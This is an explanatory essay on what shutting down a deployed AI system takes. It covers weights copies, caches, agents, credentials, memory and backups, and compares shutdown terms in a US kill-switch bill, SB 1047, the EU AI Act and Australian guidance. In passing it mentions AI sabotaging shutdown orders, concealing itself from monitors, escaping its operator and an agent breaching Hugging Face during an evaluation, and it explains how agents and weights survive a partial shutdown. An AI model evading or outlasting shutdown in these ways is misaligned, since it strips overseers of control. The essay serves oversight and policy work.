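# Shutting down an AI system whose state is spread across cloud, devices and users

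## The parts of a deployed AI system that a shutdown has to reach

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model, which is a file of numbers, and everything its operator (the organisation that runs the system) has built around the model so that people can use it. These other parts include the machines that run the model, databases of what users have told it, software that lets it act on other companies' computers, and often a smaller version of the model on users' own phones.

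Ending an ordinary program usually means stopping one process on one known machine. An AI system has no single process to stop, and removing different parts has different effects. Removing some parts stops the service at once, but they come back within minutes. Others could disappear without any user noticing, yet they hold what a restart needs. "Shutdown" can also mean several things. The mildest is a halt, after which the operator could start everything again at once. Withdrawal and retirement go further, and the most complete is erasure, after which nobody could rebuild the system from anything the operator holds.

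### An invented deployment

The following deployment is invented, figures and all, so that each stage of a shutdown has definite quantities to work on.

The system's model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Together these are called the model's weights, and an operator can run any number of copies of the model from one file of weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, the file takes up 140 GB. The operator keeps 24 copies of it across three cloud regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. It also keeps 6 fine-tuned variants, which it trained further for particular uses. Forty business customers build their own products on the service. A 4 GB version of the model runs on 200,000 phones, and the operator's databases hold 1,000,000 user profiles. The credentials the system uses to access other companies' services expire after one hour, and the operator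 keeps backups for 90 days.

The 24 cloud copies total 3,360 GB, and the phone copies total 800,000 GB, about 240 times as much. By both file count and bytes, most of this operator's weights are on hardware it does not own.

A fine-tuned variant may be a complete new file, another 140 GB, which runs without the original. Or it may be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only when a machine applies it on top of the original ones. Adapters are easy to overlook. In the platform that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes, they sit in a registry next to the agents' software, so a search of the model storage alone would miss them.

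### One request and what it leaves behind

Suppose a user opens an app that one of the 40 customers built and dictates a request. She asks for a restaurant table near her office on Friday at eight, mentions that she no longer eats meat, and asks the app to check every morning for somewhere closer.

The 4 GB model on her phone tidies the dictated text, and the app sends the text to the cloud and keeps a transcript. The model's weights were on the phone before she spoke and stay there afterwards. Similarly, Google's Chrome browser has downloaded a small language model, Gemini Nano, to desktop computers and run it locally since 2024, as Google confirmed to 9to5Google (2026). Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding the file, a little over 4 GB, on a Mac in a folder that the operating system normally hides. According to Google's *Understand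 built-in model management in Chrome*, the browser automatically deletes the model when disk space runs low or when the user has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for having it, so an operator's count of its device copies is an estimate.

In the cloud, a router passes the request to one instance, a running copy of the model with the working data of its current task. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how large clusters share out requests from agents, describes an instance's hardware as one or more GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, which together hold a full set of weights. A model the size of the invented one needs more than one GPU of a common type. *KV-LTM* (2026) estimates that 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each do not fit on a single Nvidia H200 once a tenth of its memory is set aside for other needs, though they do fit on the newer B200.

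While the instance reads the request, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every word or piece of a word, and stores them in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again. This cache can be very large. Wang and colleagues give 32 GB for a single request of 128,000 word-pieces to a 32-billion-parameter model. When GPU memory fills up, the cache spills into the machine's main memory and from there into cloud storage, so cutting the power to a GPU does not always clear it. Losing the cache only causes a delay, since any instance can recompute it from the text.

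The operator decides how long the cache lasts. OpenAI sets a maximum of 24 hours for its developer service. Operators have a commercial reason to keep caches longer, because agents often pause and then resume. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) estimates that holding the full caches of every live session of one research product would take 501.8 TB, or 140.8 TB if the operator reclaimed each one after an idle hour. *KV-LTM* proposes using caches as an assistant's long-term memory. It calculates, but did not measure, that 300 short sessions with an 8-billion-parameter model would fill about 79 GB. In a system built that way, the cache is no longer temporary, and whoever shuts the system down has to treat it as a record about a person.

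Booking the table requires an agent, which is a model connected to tools, credentials and stored instructions so that it can act over many steps. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic divides up the agents it hosts. The harness is a loop of ordinary code that calls the model and carries out the actions it specifies. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment where commands run and files are edited. A session log, stored apart from both, records every event in order. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic built this for reliability, but it also lets the agent resume after someone kills its process to stop it.

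To reach the restaurant's booking service, the agent needs a credential, the digital key that proves it may use an account. In Anthropic's design, the key stays in a vault outside the sandbox. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the real key is added when a request leaves for an approved address, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Destroying the sandbox therefore leaves the key intact. On AWS, access controls treat agents, sessions, environments, credential vaults and memory stores as separate resources, so an administrator may well be allowed to delete one but not another.

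The booking is now in the restaurant's computer, and a confirmation is in the user's inbox. Neither is on the operator's machines. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) includes such outside effects among the things an agent is accountable for, along with its memories, open tasks, permissions and triggers. Of the 435 works it surveyed, only 27 offered any way to roll back the effects of an agent's stored state.

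A shutdown also has to reach the schedule in which the agent entered the morning check. Each time the schedule fires, it starts a new session with nobody present, and between firings there is no process to find. An operator who looks only for busy machines will also miss agents that are waiting partway through a task. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 178,799 sessions from one day of commercial use and found that sessions often wait minutes to hours between steps, using no computing power but still holding their files and history.

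The remark about meat ends up in the memory store, the database outside the weights where the system keeps what it has recorded from past sessions. One person's part of that store, with her settings and history, is her user profile. The user did not ask the system to save the remark, which is normal. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people who had donated their data. It found no request to remember anything in 96% of cases, and 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share of unrequested entries, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates. Most of what a memory store holds is therefore derived memories, which the system wrote by itself and which users may not know exist. These memories do not always stay in one place,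 since several agents can share a store and developers can export its contents as files, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

The last parts on the list are logs and backups. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection records for up to 30 days, and keeps conversations and agents until the customer deletes them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it. In the invented deployment, that night's backup copies the memory store and keeps the line about meat for 90 days, even if the user deletes the original the next morning.

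### What stops the system and what can restart it

For each part, an operator needs to know both whether losing it would stop the service and whether leaving it intact would let someone restart the service, since the answers often differ.

| Part | If every copy goes | If it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the cloud | No new instance can start | Any suitable machine can run the model again |
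| Fine-tuned variants | Some customers lose their version; the original still runs | A complete file runs alone; an adapter needs the original weights |
| Running instances | Service stops until someone starts new ones | The system is still on |
| Key-value caches | The next answer takes longer | A resumed session starts faster; nothing runs from a cache alone |
| Session logs and agent instructions | Unfinished work is lost; the model still answers | A new harness can resume the work, given a model |
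| Credentials | Agents cannot enter outside services | Whoever holds them can act until they expire or the service revokes them |
| Schedules | No session starts by itself | Sessions start again as soon as instances are available |
| Memory stores and user profiles | Answers continue without personal history | The personal history returns, with this model or another |
| Phone copies | Features on the phone stop; the cloud service continues | The small model runs with no server at all |
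| Backups | Nothing stops | Whatever they contain can return for up to 90 days |

Switching off a server removes one running instance. The weights in its GPU memory are lost, but the weights file on its disk remains, and the invented operator has 23 other copies. Users might not notice the shutdown, because the router can send their next message to a different instance, which continues the conversation. This is possible because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model keeps no record between requests and each request carries the whole conversation.

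Switching off all the servers that run the model interrupts it only briefly if a copy of the weights survives anywhere. Copying the 140 GB file over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link takes 112 seconds. The receiving machine needs standard software and enough GPU memory, which two H200s provide. It does not have to belong to the operator or be in one of the three regions. The operator also does not always control every machine that normally runs its model. Anthropic's models, for instance, are also available through platforms that Amazon and Google run themselves, and switching off Anthropic's own servers would not affect those platforms.

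The 4 GB model on the phones runs independently of the full 140 GB model. If every data centre were shut down, it would still answer users on 200,000 phones, though less well. Nobody can recover the full model from it.

The weights are the one part that matters for shutting down a model, but an agent can change models. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) moved one working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced the OpenAI software and model that ran it with Anthropic's, then switched its chat service from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and the identifiers of 22 past tasks stayed the same. The evidence is limited because Zhao and Zhao built the software they were testing, and no unfinished task was pending during those moves. In a separate trial, however, a simple two-stage calculation begun on one machine did resume on another.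 Together, these results show that an agent can continue after its model is erased if its memory and task records survive and another model is available.

Zhao and Zhao also separate an agent's memory from its authority to act. Their software accepts only one copy as the rightful successor, even when another has identical memories. But the check works only on copies that run through that software, so it can't stop a detached copy with working credentials. The service that accepts those credentials has to block it. In the restaurant case, someone with a copy of the session log and a fresh credential could cancel Friday's table at any time in the next hour, even with all 24 copies of the weights switched off.

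## Deciding which kind of shutdown is meant

An operator can truthfully say that it has shut a system down whether it has switched off its servers for ten minutes or destroyed every file it had. People who hear this cannot tell whether the system could be back this afternoon, next year or never. Halt, withdrawal, retirement and erasure therefore need definitions precise enough for someone to check which of them an operator has reached.

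### Four end states

A system has halted when no instance of it is computing, though the operator could start one again at once. Suppose one of the invented operator's 6 fine-tuned variants serves a single customer's office staff. At four in the morning nobody is using it, so the operator's software switches off the idle instances to save money. The variant has halted, but nobody has withdrawn it. Its address still accepts requests, and the first employee to log in gets an answer once a machine has loaded the weights.

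Withdrawal means that users and customers can no longer reach the system, even if the operator still runs it privately. For example, the operator might close the public address and cancel all 40 customers' access while two engineers keep an instance running to find out what went wrong. An operator can also halt the system's computing without withdrawing access, and in an emergency it will often want to do both. Neither is permanent; the engineers could reopen the address tomorrow, for example.

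Retirement takes the system out of service for good, while the operator keeps the weights or other state. On the day it happens, it can look exactly like a withdrawal, because the two differ in what the operator has decided about the future. Outsiders can't observe that decision, only the steps that make it hard to reverse. For example, an operator retires a system when it ends all 40 contracts, gives up its GPUs, deletes 23 of the 24 copies of the weights and locks the last one in an archive for researchers. This is far from erasure, because the archived file could be on a rented machine two minutes after someone changed their mind.

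Erasure is complete when nobody could rebuild the system from anything the operator holds. In the invented deployment, backups last 90 days. If they include the weights, deletion does not complete the erasure until the backups expire or the operator makes them unreadable. Because this definition covers only what the operator holds, a thief's copy of the weights would survive a perfect erasure, and so would the small model on users' phones. The operator might also keep its training data and code, from which it could train another model of similar ability for roughly the original price. It is hard to say whether that model would be the same system.

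### What a shutdown claim has to name

An operator who claims to have shut down a system should state which end state it reached, for which copies, by what time, and what evidence supports the claim.

If the description of a shutdown doesn't specify which copies it covers, an operator can announce a halt while copies on 200,000 phones are still running. If it doesn't specify a time, readers can't tell that parts of the system stop on different schedules. For example, the operator may stop every instance at noon while the agents' credentials still work until one o'clock. The evidence also has to match the intended end state. A refused request from a customer's account is good evidence that the operator has withdrawn access, but it isn't evidence of a halt, because the operator may still be running the model internally.

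The invented operator might make one of these four claims instead of "the system has been shut down", each following from a different decision at noon on 1 March 2027.

- Halt: "Since 12:00 UTC on 1 March, no instance of the 70-billion-parameter model or its 6 variants has been running in our three cloud regions. Our evidence is the process list from each region and continuous GPU power readings. This claim does not cover phones."
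- Withdrawal: "Since 12:00 UTC on 1 March, no user and none of our 40 customers has been able to get an answer from the cloud model or its variants, and no schedule has been able to start a session. We sent a request from each customer's account, and the router refused all 40. Our engineers are still running one instance. This claim does not cover phones."
- Retirement: "By 31 March we had permanently ended the cloud service and all 40 contracts, and deleted 23 of our 24 copies of the weights. We keep the last copy and the 6 variants in an archive that no production machine can read. Our evidence is the storage provider's deletion records and the archive's access list. The phone model continues as a separate product."
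- Erasure: "Since the end of 30 May we have held no readable copy of the cloud model's weights, its variants or the 1,000,000 user profiles. We deleted the live copies on 1 March. The last backup containing them, from that morning, expired 90 days later. Our evidence is the deletion records, the backup system's expiry log and a failed attempt to restore. This claim does not cover phones."

All four operators could have issued the same press release. The withdrawal claim has to mention scheduled tasks, because a user who has closed the app is not "reaching" the system when her morning restaurant check runs. Otherwise, an operator could satisfy the claim by cutting off every user while leaving a million scheduled tasks running.

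### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

People easily confuse these states, as a case from 2026 shows. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive, issued on national security grounds, ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available (company statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

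CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic can't verify its users' nationality at scale, so it could exclude foreigners only by excluding everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). That piece summarizes an article by Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the United States has great power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

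The two models came back at different times. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, according to Fortune (2026), and about 200 firms had access to Mythos through an invitation-only cybersecurity programme. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of approved organisations while Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers were due to get it back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

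The end state was withdrawal, because customers lost access and withdrawal requires nothing more. There is no public evidence of a halt. The directive did not bar American employees from running the models, and Anthropic announced only that it was cutting off customers. The quick return rules out retirement and erasure. Nobody retrains a frontier model overnight, so Anthropic must have kept the weights throughout. Yet both the Small Wars Journal summary and the members of Congress who later cited the episode called it a shutdown.

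The last week of June also shows why a claim must list the copies it covers. "Anthropic has withdrawn Fable 5" was true that week, but approved organisations were allowed a version of the technology with fewer safeguards. A reader could easily have concluded from the claim that nobody outside the company was using the technology.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the directive, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government a power designed for this purpose. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offered it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

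The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring such companies to keep four technical abilities:

- to stop inference, which means to stop the model computing answers;
- to terminate user access;
- to suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- to "shut down such technology".

Stopping inference is a halt, and terminating user access is a withdrawal. Suspending one account is a withdrawal for that account. The bill doesn't define the fourth ability, but because it lists that ability separately from the other three, a court would probably look for a further meaning. It cannot mean erasure, at least under an emergency order, because a company that receives such an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the system's automatic records of its own operation). That leaves retirement, or a halt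 and a withdrawal together, which would put very different demands on a company. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, which might settle the matter, but they are due 180 days after enactment, so the binding rules could take effect three months before anyone explains the fourth ability.

Before an emergency order could be issued, the department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate and could call for any of the four abilities. The company would then have to notify operators and users where practicable and confirm its compliance to the department, which would have to verify it by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours,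 but the order would stand in the meantime. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for general violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. Defying an order for 18 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable, could cost a company $360 million.

The confirmation would be supported by strong evidence but would otherwise be a weak shutdown claim. The bill's deadline is "as soon as practicable". The bill does not require the company to list copies, and it does not mention variants, backups, or copies on phones and customers' machines. The company could therefore confirm that it had "shut down" the system and pass the audit without either side saying what the shutdown covered.

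*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a range of powers from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill's sponsors argue for this range because incidents vary in severity. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider requiring graduated measures: slowing the system or limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

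*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, independently supports this approach. It says that a stop can act on anything from a single chip to an entire data centre, and that broader stops cause more collateral disruption. It recommends looking for the least disruptive measure that ends the incident. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, controlled by different companies.

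The June case supports the sponsors only partly. A narrower power helps when the company can identify whom to exclude. The order Anthropic received was already narrow, but the company had to cut everyone off because it could not tell which users the order covered. A power to suspend particular accounts would have had the same problem if those accounts were still chosen by nationality.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, object that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, when that would be justified and what they would switch off. H.R. 9917 settles who would use one and partly settles when, but leaves unclear what would be switched off. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop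 a system and neglect how anyone would do it. They examine cutting the electricity and conclude that US authorities could not lawfully do this fast enough. They add that it might not work anyway, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

The definition of a covered incident leaves further gaps. It includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
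- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All of these must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's office cited two recent events as reasons for the bill, but it is doubtful that either would have triggered an emergency order. One was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it has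 no rule for tests that end up affecting outside systems, though the department could argue that the testing ended when the agent broke into another company's computers. The second was the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the office's release attributes to the models' advanced hacking abilities. A dangerous ability alone is not a covered incident. Lieu has also acknowledged, in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year amid ongoing* (2026), that the bill as written does not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

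In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Definitions in California and the European Union

The California Legislature tried to define "shutdown" in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. Before training a very large model, developers would have been required to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

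The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model, the model itself where the developer controls it, and all derivatives that the developer controls. In the terms used here, this is a halt, because the developer could have kept every file and restarted the next day. But the definition was better than H.R. 9917's in one respect, since it named what had to stop. That included training runs, which are easy to overlook in a claim about users and customers.

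Much then depended on the word "controlled", which SB 1047 did not define. The hypothetical operator clearly controls its 24 cloud copies and 6 variants. Its control over the phones is less clear, because it can send them an update that removes the 4 GB model, but it doesn't own them and can't make a phone that is switched off install the update. A copy on a customer's own server would probably have fallen outside the definition of "full shutdown", so a developer could have completed one while other people went on running its model.

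The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses three separate terms. Its rules for high-risk systems call for a stop button or similar procedure that lets the people overseeing a system halt it in a safe state. Requiring a safe state is useful because an agent may be halted partway through a task. If it has cancelled a user's old restaurant booking but not yet made the new one, halting it leaves the user without a table.

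The Act also defines withdrawal and recall. Its "withdrawal" is narrower than the word suggests. It means preventing a system that is still in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, so organisations that already have the system can keep using it. A recall does affect those organisations, because it aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Anthropic's action in June 2026 cut off existing customers, so it was closer to a recall than a withdrawal in the Act's terms.

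| Legal term | Nearest end state | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference (H.R. 9917) | Halt | Which copies and variants |
| Terminate user access (H.R. 9917) | Withdrawal | Whether scheduled agents count as users |
| Shut down (H.R. 9917) | Undefined | Nearly everything, though an emergency order rules out erasure |
| Full shutdown (SB 1047) | Halt, including training | What "controlled" means |
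| Stop (EU AI Act) | Halt, in a safe state | Copies of the system elsewhere |
| Withdrawal (EU AI Act) | None: only new supply ends | Everyone who already has the system |
| Recall (EU AI Act) | Withdrawal or retirement | Whether the provider keeps the weights |

None of these terms means erasure. That is sensible in an emergency, because investigators will want the weights as evidence. But anyone who hears that a government has ordered a system "shut down" should assume that the system still exists.

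### When the same system comes back

A claim that a system is permanently gone is false if the same system returns, so checking it requires a way to tell whether two systems are the same. For weights, the obvious test is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. If a restored 140 GB file has the same hash as the old one, the same model is back.

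A different hash does not show that a file holds a different model. Storing each of the 70 billion parameters in 1 byte instead of 2 produces a 70 GB file that has an entirely different hash but behaves much like the original. A few minutes of further training would also change the hash. An operator that searched its storage only for the old hash would miss both files.

SB 1047 took a broader view. Its "derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies with modifications other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Fine-tuned copies counted as derivatives up to a limit of 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, beyond which the result could be a new covered model with duties of its own. That limit is very high. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each word-piece of text, so fine-tuning the invented model on a billion word-pieces takes about 4 × 10^20 operations,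 some 70,000 times less. (The invented model is itself probably too small for the bill to have covered it.)

Read literally, however, the clause on fine-tuning covers only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million. A variant that someone made for $50,000 would be neither a derivative under that clause nor a new model. A court might have closed this gap, for instance by treating the variant as a copy combined with other software, but a shutdown claim shouldn't rely on that. It can instead cover "the weights and any file made from them".

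That wording doesn't cover a model that the operator retrains from scratch on the same data. Training normally begins from random numbers, so the second run produces different weights, and it uses no files from the old model. The result is a new system if descent is the test. But if the operator shut down the old model because it could break into banks, the new one probably can too, and the public would have good reason to feel cheated if told the system had been erased.

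Agents raise a different difficulty because an agent can outlast its model, as one did in the trials by Zhao and Zhao. Their rule accepts only one copy as the rightful successor. That is a good way to decide which copy may use the agent's accounts, but confirming a shutdown requires counting every copy that could carry on the work, including copies the rule rejects.

Which parts of a returning system matter therefore depends on why the operator shut it down. If the system had a dangerous ability, the weights and everything made from them matter, and a retrained model may matter as much, but the product name and user profiles do not. If an agent was carrying out a harmful task, the danger lies in its instructions, session log, memory and credentials, so restarting it with another company's model would bring the problem back. If a user objected to what the system had recorded about her, only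 her profile and the derived memories matter, and the model can keep running.

Fable 5 returned in July under its old name, after Anthropic had made its security commitments. If those commitments changed only the safeguards around the model, customers got the same weights in a different system. A government worried about misuse of the weights would then consider it the same model.

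## Listing every copy and deciding what must be kept

An operator can truthfully claim to have shut down only the copies it knows it has. Before deleting anything, it needs to list every part of the system, where each part is, who controls it, and whether anyone has a duty to keep it. No single record contains all of this, so the operator has to compile the list from records created for other purposes, such as paying bills.

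### Building the inventory

The operator in this invented example first has to decide what counts as one item. A workable rule is to count anything one person could delete, stop or revoke in a single step. Under this rule, each of the 24 cloud copies of the weights is a separate item. The database of 1,000,000 profiles is one item, and so is the whole set of phone copies, because one update can remove the model from every phone that installs it.

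| Part | Where to look | What that record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Storage listings | Accounts nobody remembered to search; engineers' own machines |
| Compressed and fine-tuned versions | Model registry, training records | Files that someone made outside the usual software |
| Running instances | Cloud invoices | Hardware that the operator owns or a partner runs |
| Memory stores | Database listings | Exported files and test copies |
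| Logs | Logging settings | Records on customers' servers |
| Credentials | Identity system, vault | Keys pasted into scripts; trust settings at other companies |
| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler's job list | Schedules inside other companies' automation tools |
| Delegated work | Session logs, task lists | Work that a recipient passed on again |
| Outside services | Network logs, invoices | Free services that no agent contacted in the period the logs cover |

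A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights from partway through training. One from the last day of training may work almost as well as the finished model, so deleting all 24 finished copies achieves little if that checkpoint survives. Searching by file size can miss copies because operators often store weights in pieces. For example, a search for 140 GB files would miss a copy split into 28 pieces of 5 GB.

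Invoices are much better at revealing running instances than stored files. A machine with two large GPUs costs thousands of dollars a month, and somebody will ask about it. A forgotten 140 GB copy of the weights costs roughly $3 a month, at about two cents per gigabyte. Network logs may show that 140 GB was sent out, but encryption usually hides what it was.

Credentials are harder to list because some of the settings that grant access are on someone else's system. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* gives the example of an agent in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, that can also enter Google Cloud because someone configured Google Cloud to trust Entra's tokens. Deleting the agent's key does not remove that setting. One specialist interviewed in the article recommends giving every agent its own key. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the records which of them used it,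 and revoking it stops all ten.

Another specialist recommended to IT Brew auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before removing it. That would catch the user's daily restaurant check but could miss a job that runs once a quarter, so the operator also needs the scheduler's list of jobs.

Many organisations would start from an incomplete list. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*), 82% of organisations had AI agents running that they had not known about, and only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A company that sells agent security commissioned the survey, so the 82% deserves some caution. The agents' locations are more useful for building an inventory. They were most often in internal scripts, language-model platforms, online software with built-in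 automation, and workflows made by developers (Cloud Security Alliance, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*). Activity logs may not be enough to identify them, since 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

Other companies hold some of the records. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers have been able to keep prompts and responses from its Mythos and Fable models on their own servers since November 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that a customer can export its usage by key and model from Anthropic's console, but Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms.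 The invented operator would have to ask each of its 40 customers what they hold and note in the inventory which of them answered.

Each entry should also show where the item came from and what depends on it. Ding and colleagues suggest recording the source of each piece of an agent's state, what permits it to influence an action, and whether anyone can roll it back. An item's source often leads to further copies, as when a summary in one database points back to a transcript in another.

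It is easy to miss a dependency when deciding what to delete. In November 2026 about 200 volunteers were tidying an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some 175,000 files long, and deleting definitions that no other file used. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) examined 454,574 such definitions and found that 96.5% were used inside their own file. One volunteer searched inside the files before deleting eight definitions, but the search missed a name that came after a dot. The proof no longer compiled, and three minutes later another change restored six of the definitions. An operator could make the same mistake by searching its settings for the name of a weights file when an adapter refers to that file by its hash. Unlike the volunteers, the operator might have no old version to restore.

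The inventory also goes out of date while people are compiling it. If engineers list the storage at noon and the backup runs at midnight, the list is missing the new copy. The operator should pause whatever creates copies, or repeat the listing just before it acts.

### The Australian government's checklist

Australia has published an official checklist for this work. In July 2025 its Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced a technical standard for government use of AI whose last phase covers retirement. Australian Government's *Statement 40* requires agencies to make a decommissioning plan, and Australian Government's *Statement 41* requires them to carry out the shutdown. Between them they contain six numbered criteria:

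- 142: define which components the agency will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why;
- 143: analyse the effects on operations, people and legal duties, including dependencies;
- 144: tell staff, partners and users the schedule, the reasons and the alternatives;
- 145: keep the system's compliance records, including those from the retirement itself;
- 146: disable computing resources dedicated to the system;
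- 147: wipe or repurpose servers, storage and network parts, and end cloud services, "ensuring no data remains".

An Australian Government addendum on AI agents extends criterion 147 by requiring agencies to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and other resources.

An agency that followed these criteria would avoid some common mistakes. For example, criterion 143 requires it to look for dependencies before it deletes anything. But criterion 142 depends on the agency already knowing what its components are, and neither the criteria nor the addendum mentions weights, credentials, scheduled jobs or copies on other people's equipment. The instruction to ensure that no data remains doesn't include a method, a deadline or a test, and an agency that rents cloud storage has no disk of its own to wipe.

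The requirements can also conflict. Criterion 145 calls for keeping any records related to the system, while the addendum calls for removing or repurposing each agent's logs. An agency could satisfy both by moving the logs to an archive, but the text does not mention this option or specify whether to "decommission" a memory means to delete it or only to disconnect it. The invented operator could meet all six requirements and still not know which of the four end states it had reached.

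The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a shorter list, which myctrl.tools' *GV-1.7-002* reproduces. It includes data leaks after decommissioning and users' emotional entanglement with the system, which the Australian criteria do not name. Like those criteria, it lists things to consider but does not explain how to find them.

### Estimating what the searches missed

An operator can estimate how many items are missing from its inventory by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the operator's engineers search storage listings, the model registry and the scheduler, while outside auditors search invoices and network logs. The engineers find 120 items and the auditors find 90, with 72 on both lists.

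The engineers found 72 of the auditors' 90 items, or 80%. If they also found 80% of everything, then their 120 items are 80% of the total, which must be 150:

120 × 90 / 72 = 150

Together the teams found 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different items, so the estimate is that 12 remain unfound.

Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its introduction to software inspection to 1992, as a way to estimate how many faults the inspectors had missed. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) gives the reasoning for two inspectors. If there are *N* faults and the inspectors find each one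 with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they should find about *Np*₁ and *Np*₂ faults, with about *Np*₁*p*₂ on both lists. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives *N*.

This works only if an item on one list is no more likely than any other item to be on the other list. Two searches of the same records don't meet that condition. Suppose the example system really has 200 items, 50 of which appear in no record that either team checks. The lists could still contain 120 and 90 items, with 72 in common, and the formula would still give 150. The operator would believe that 12 items were missing from both lists, when the true number was 62.

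The same error arises when one team learns what the other has found. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes this in Norway's registers of deaths at work. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death, the doctor who completes the death certificate probably also hears that it was work-related. A death in one register is then likely to be in another, and the large overlap makes the registers look more complete than they are. If the invented auditors had seen the engineers' list and the two lists had shared 85 items, the estimated total would fall to 127 and only 2 items would appear to be missing.

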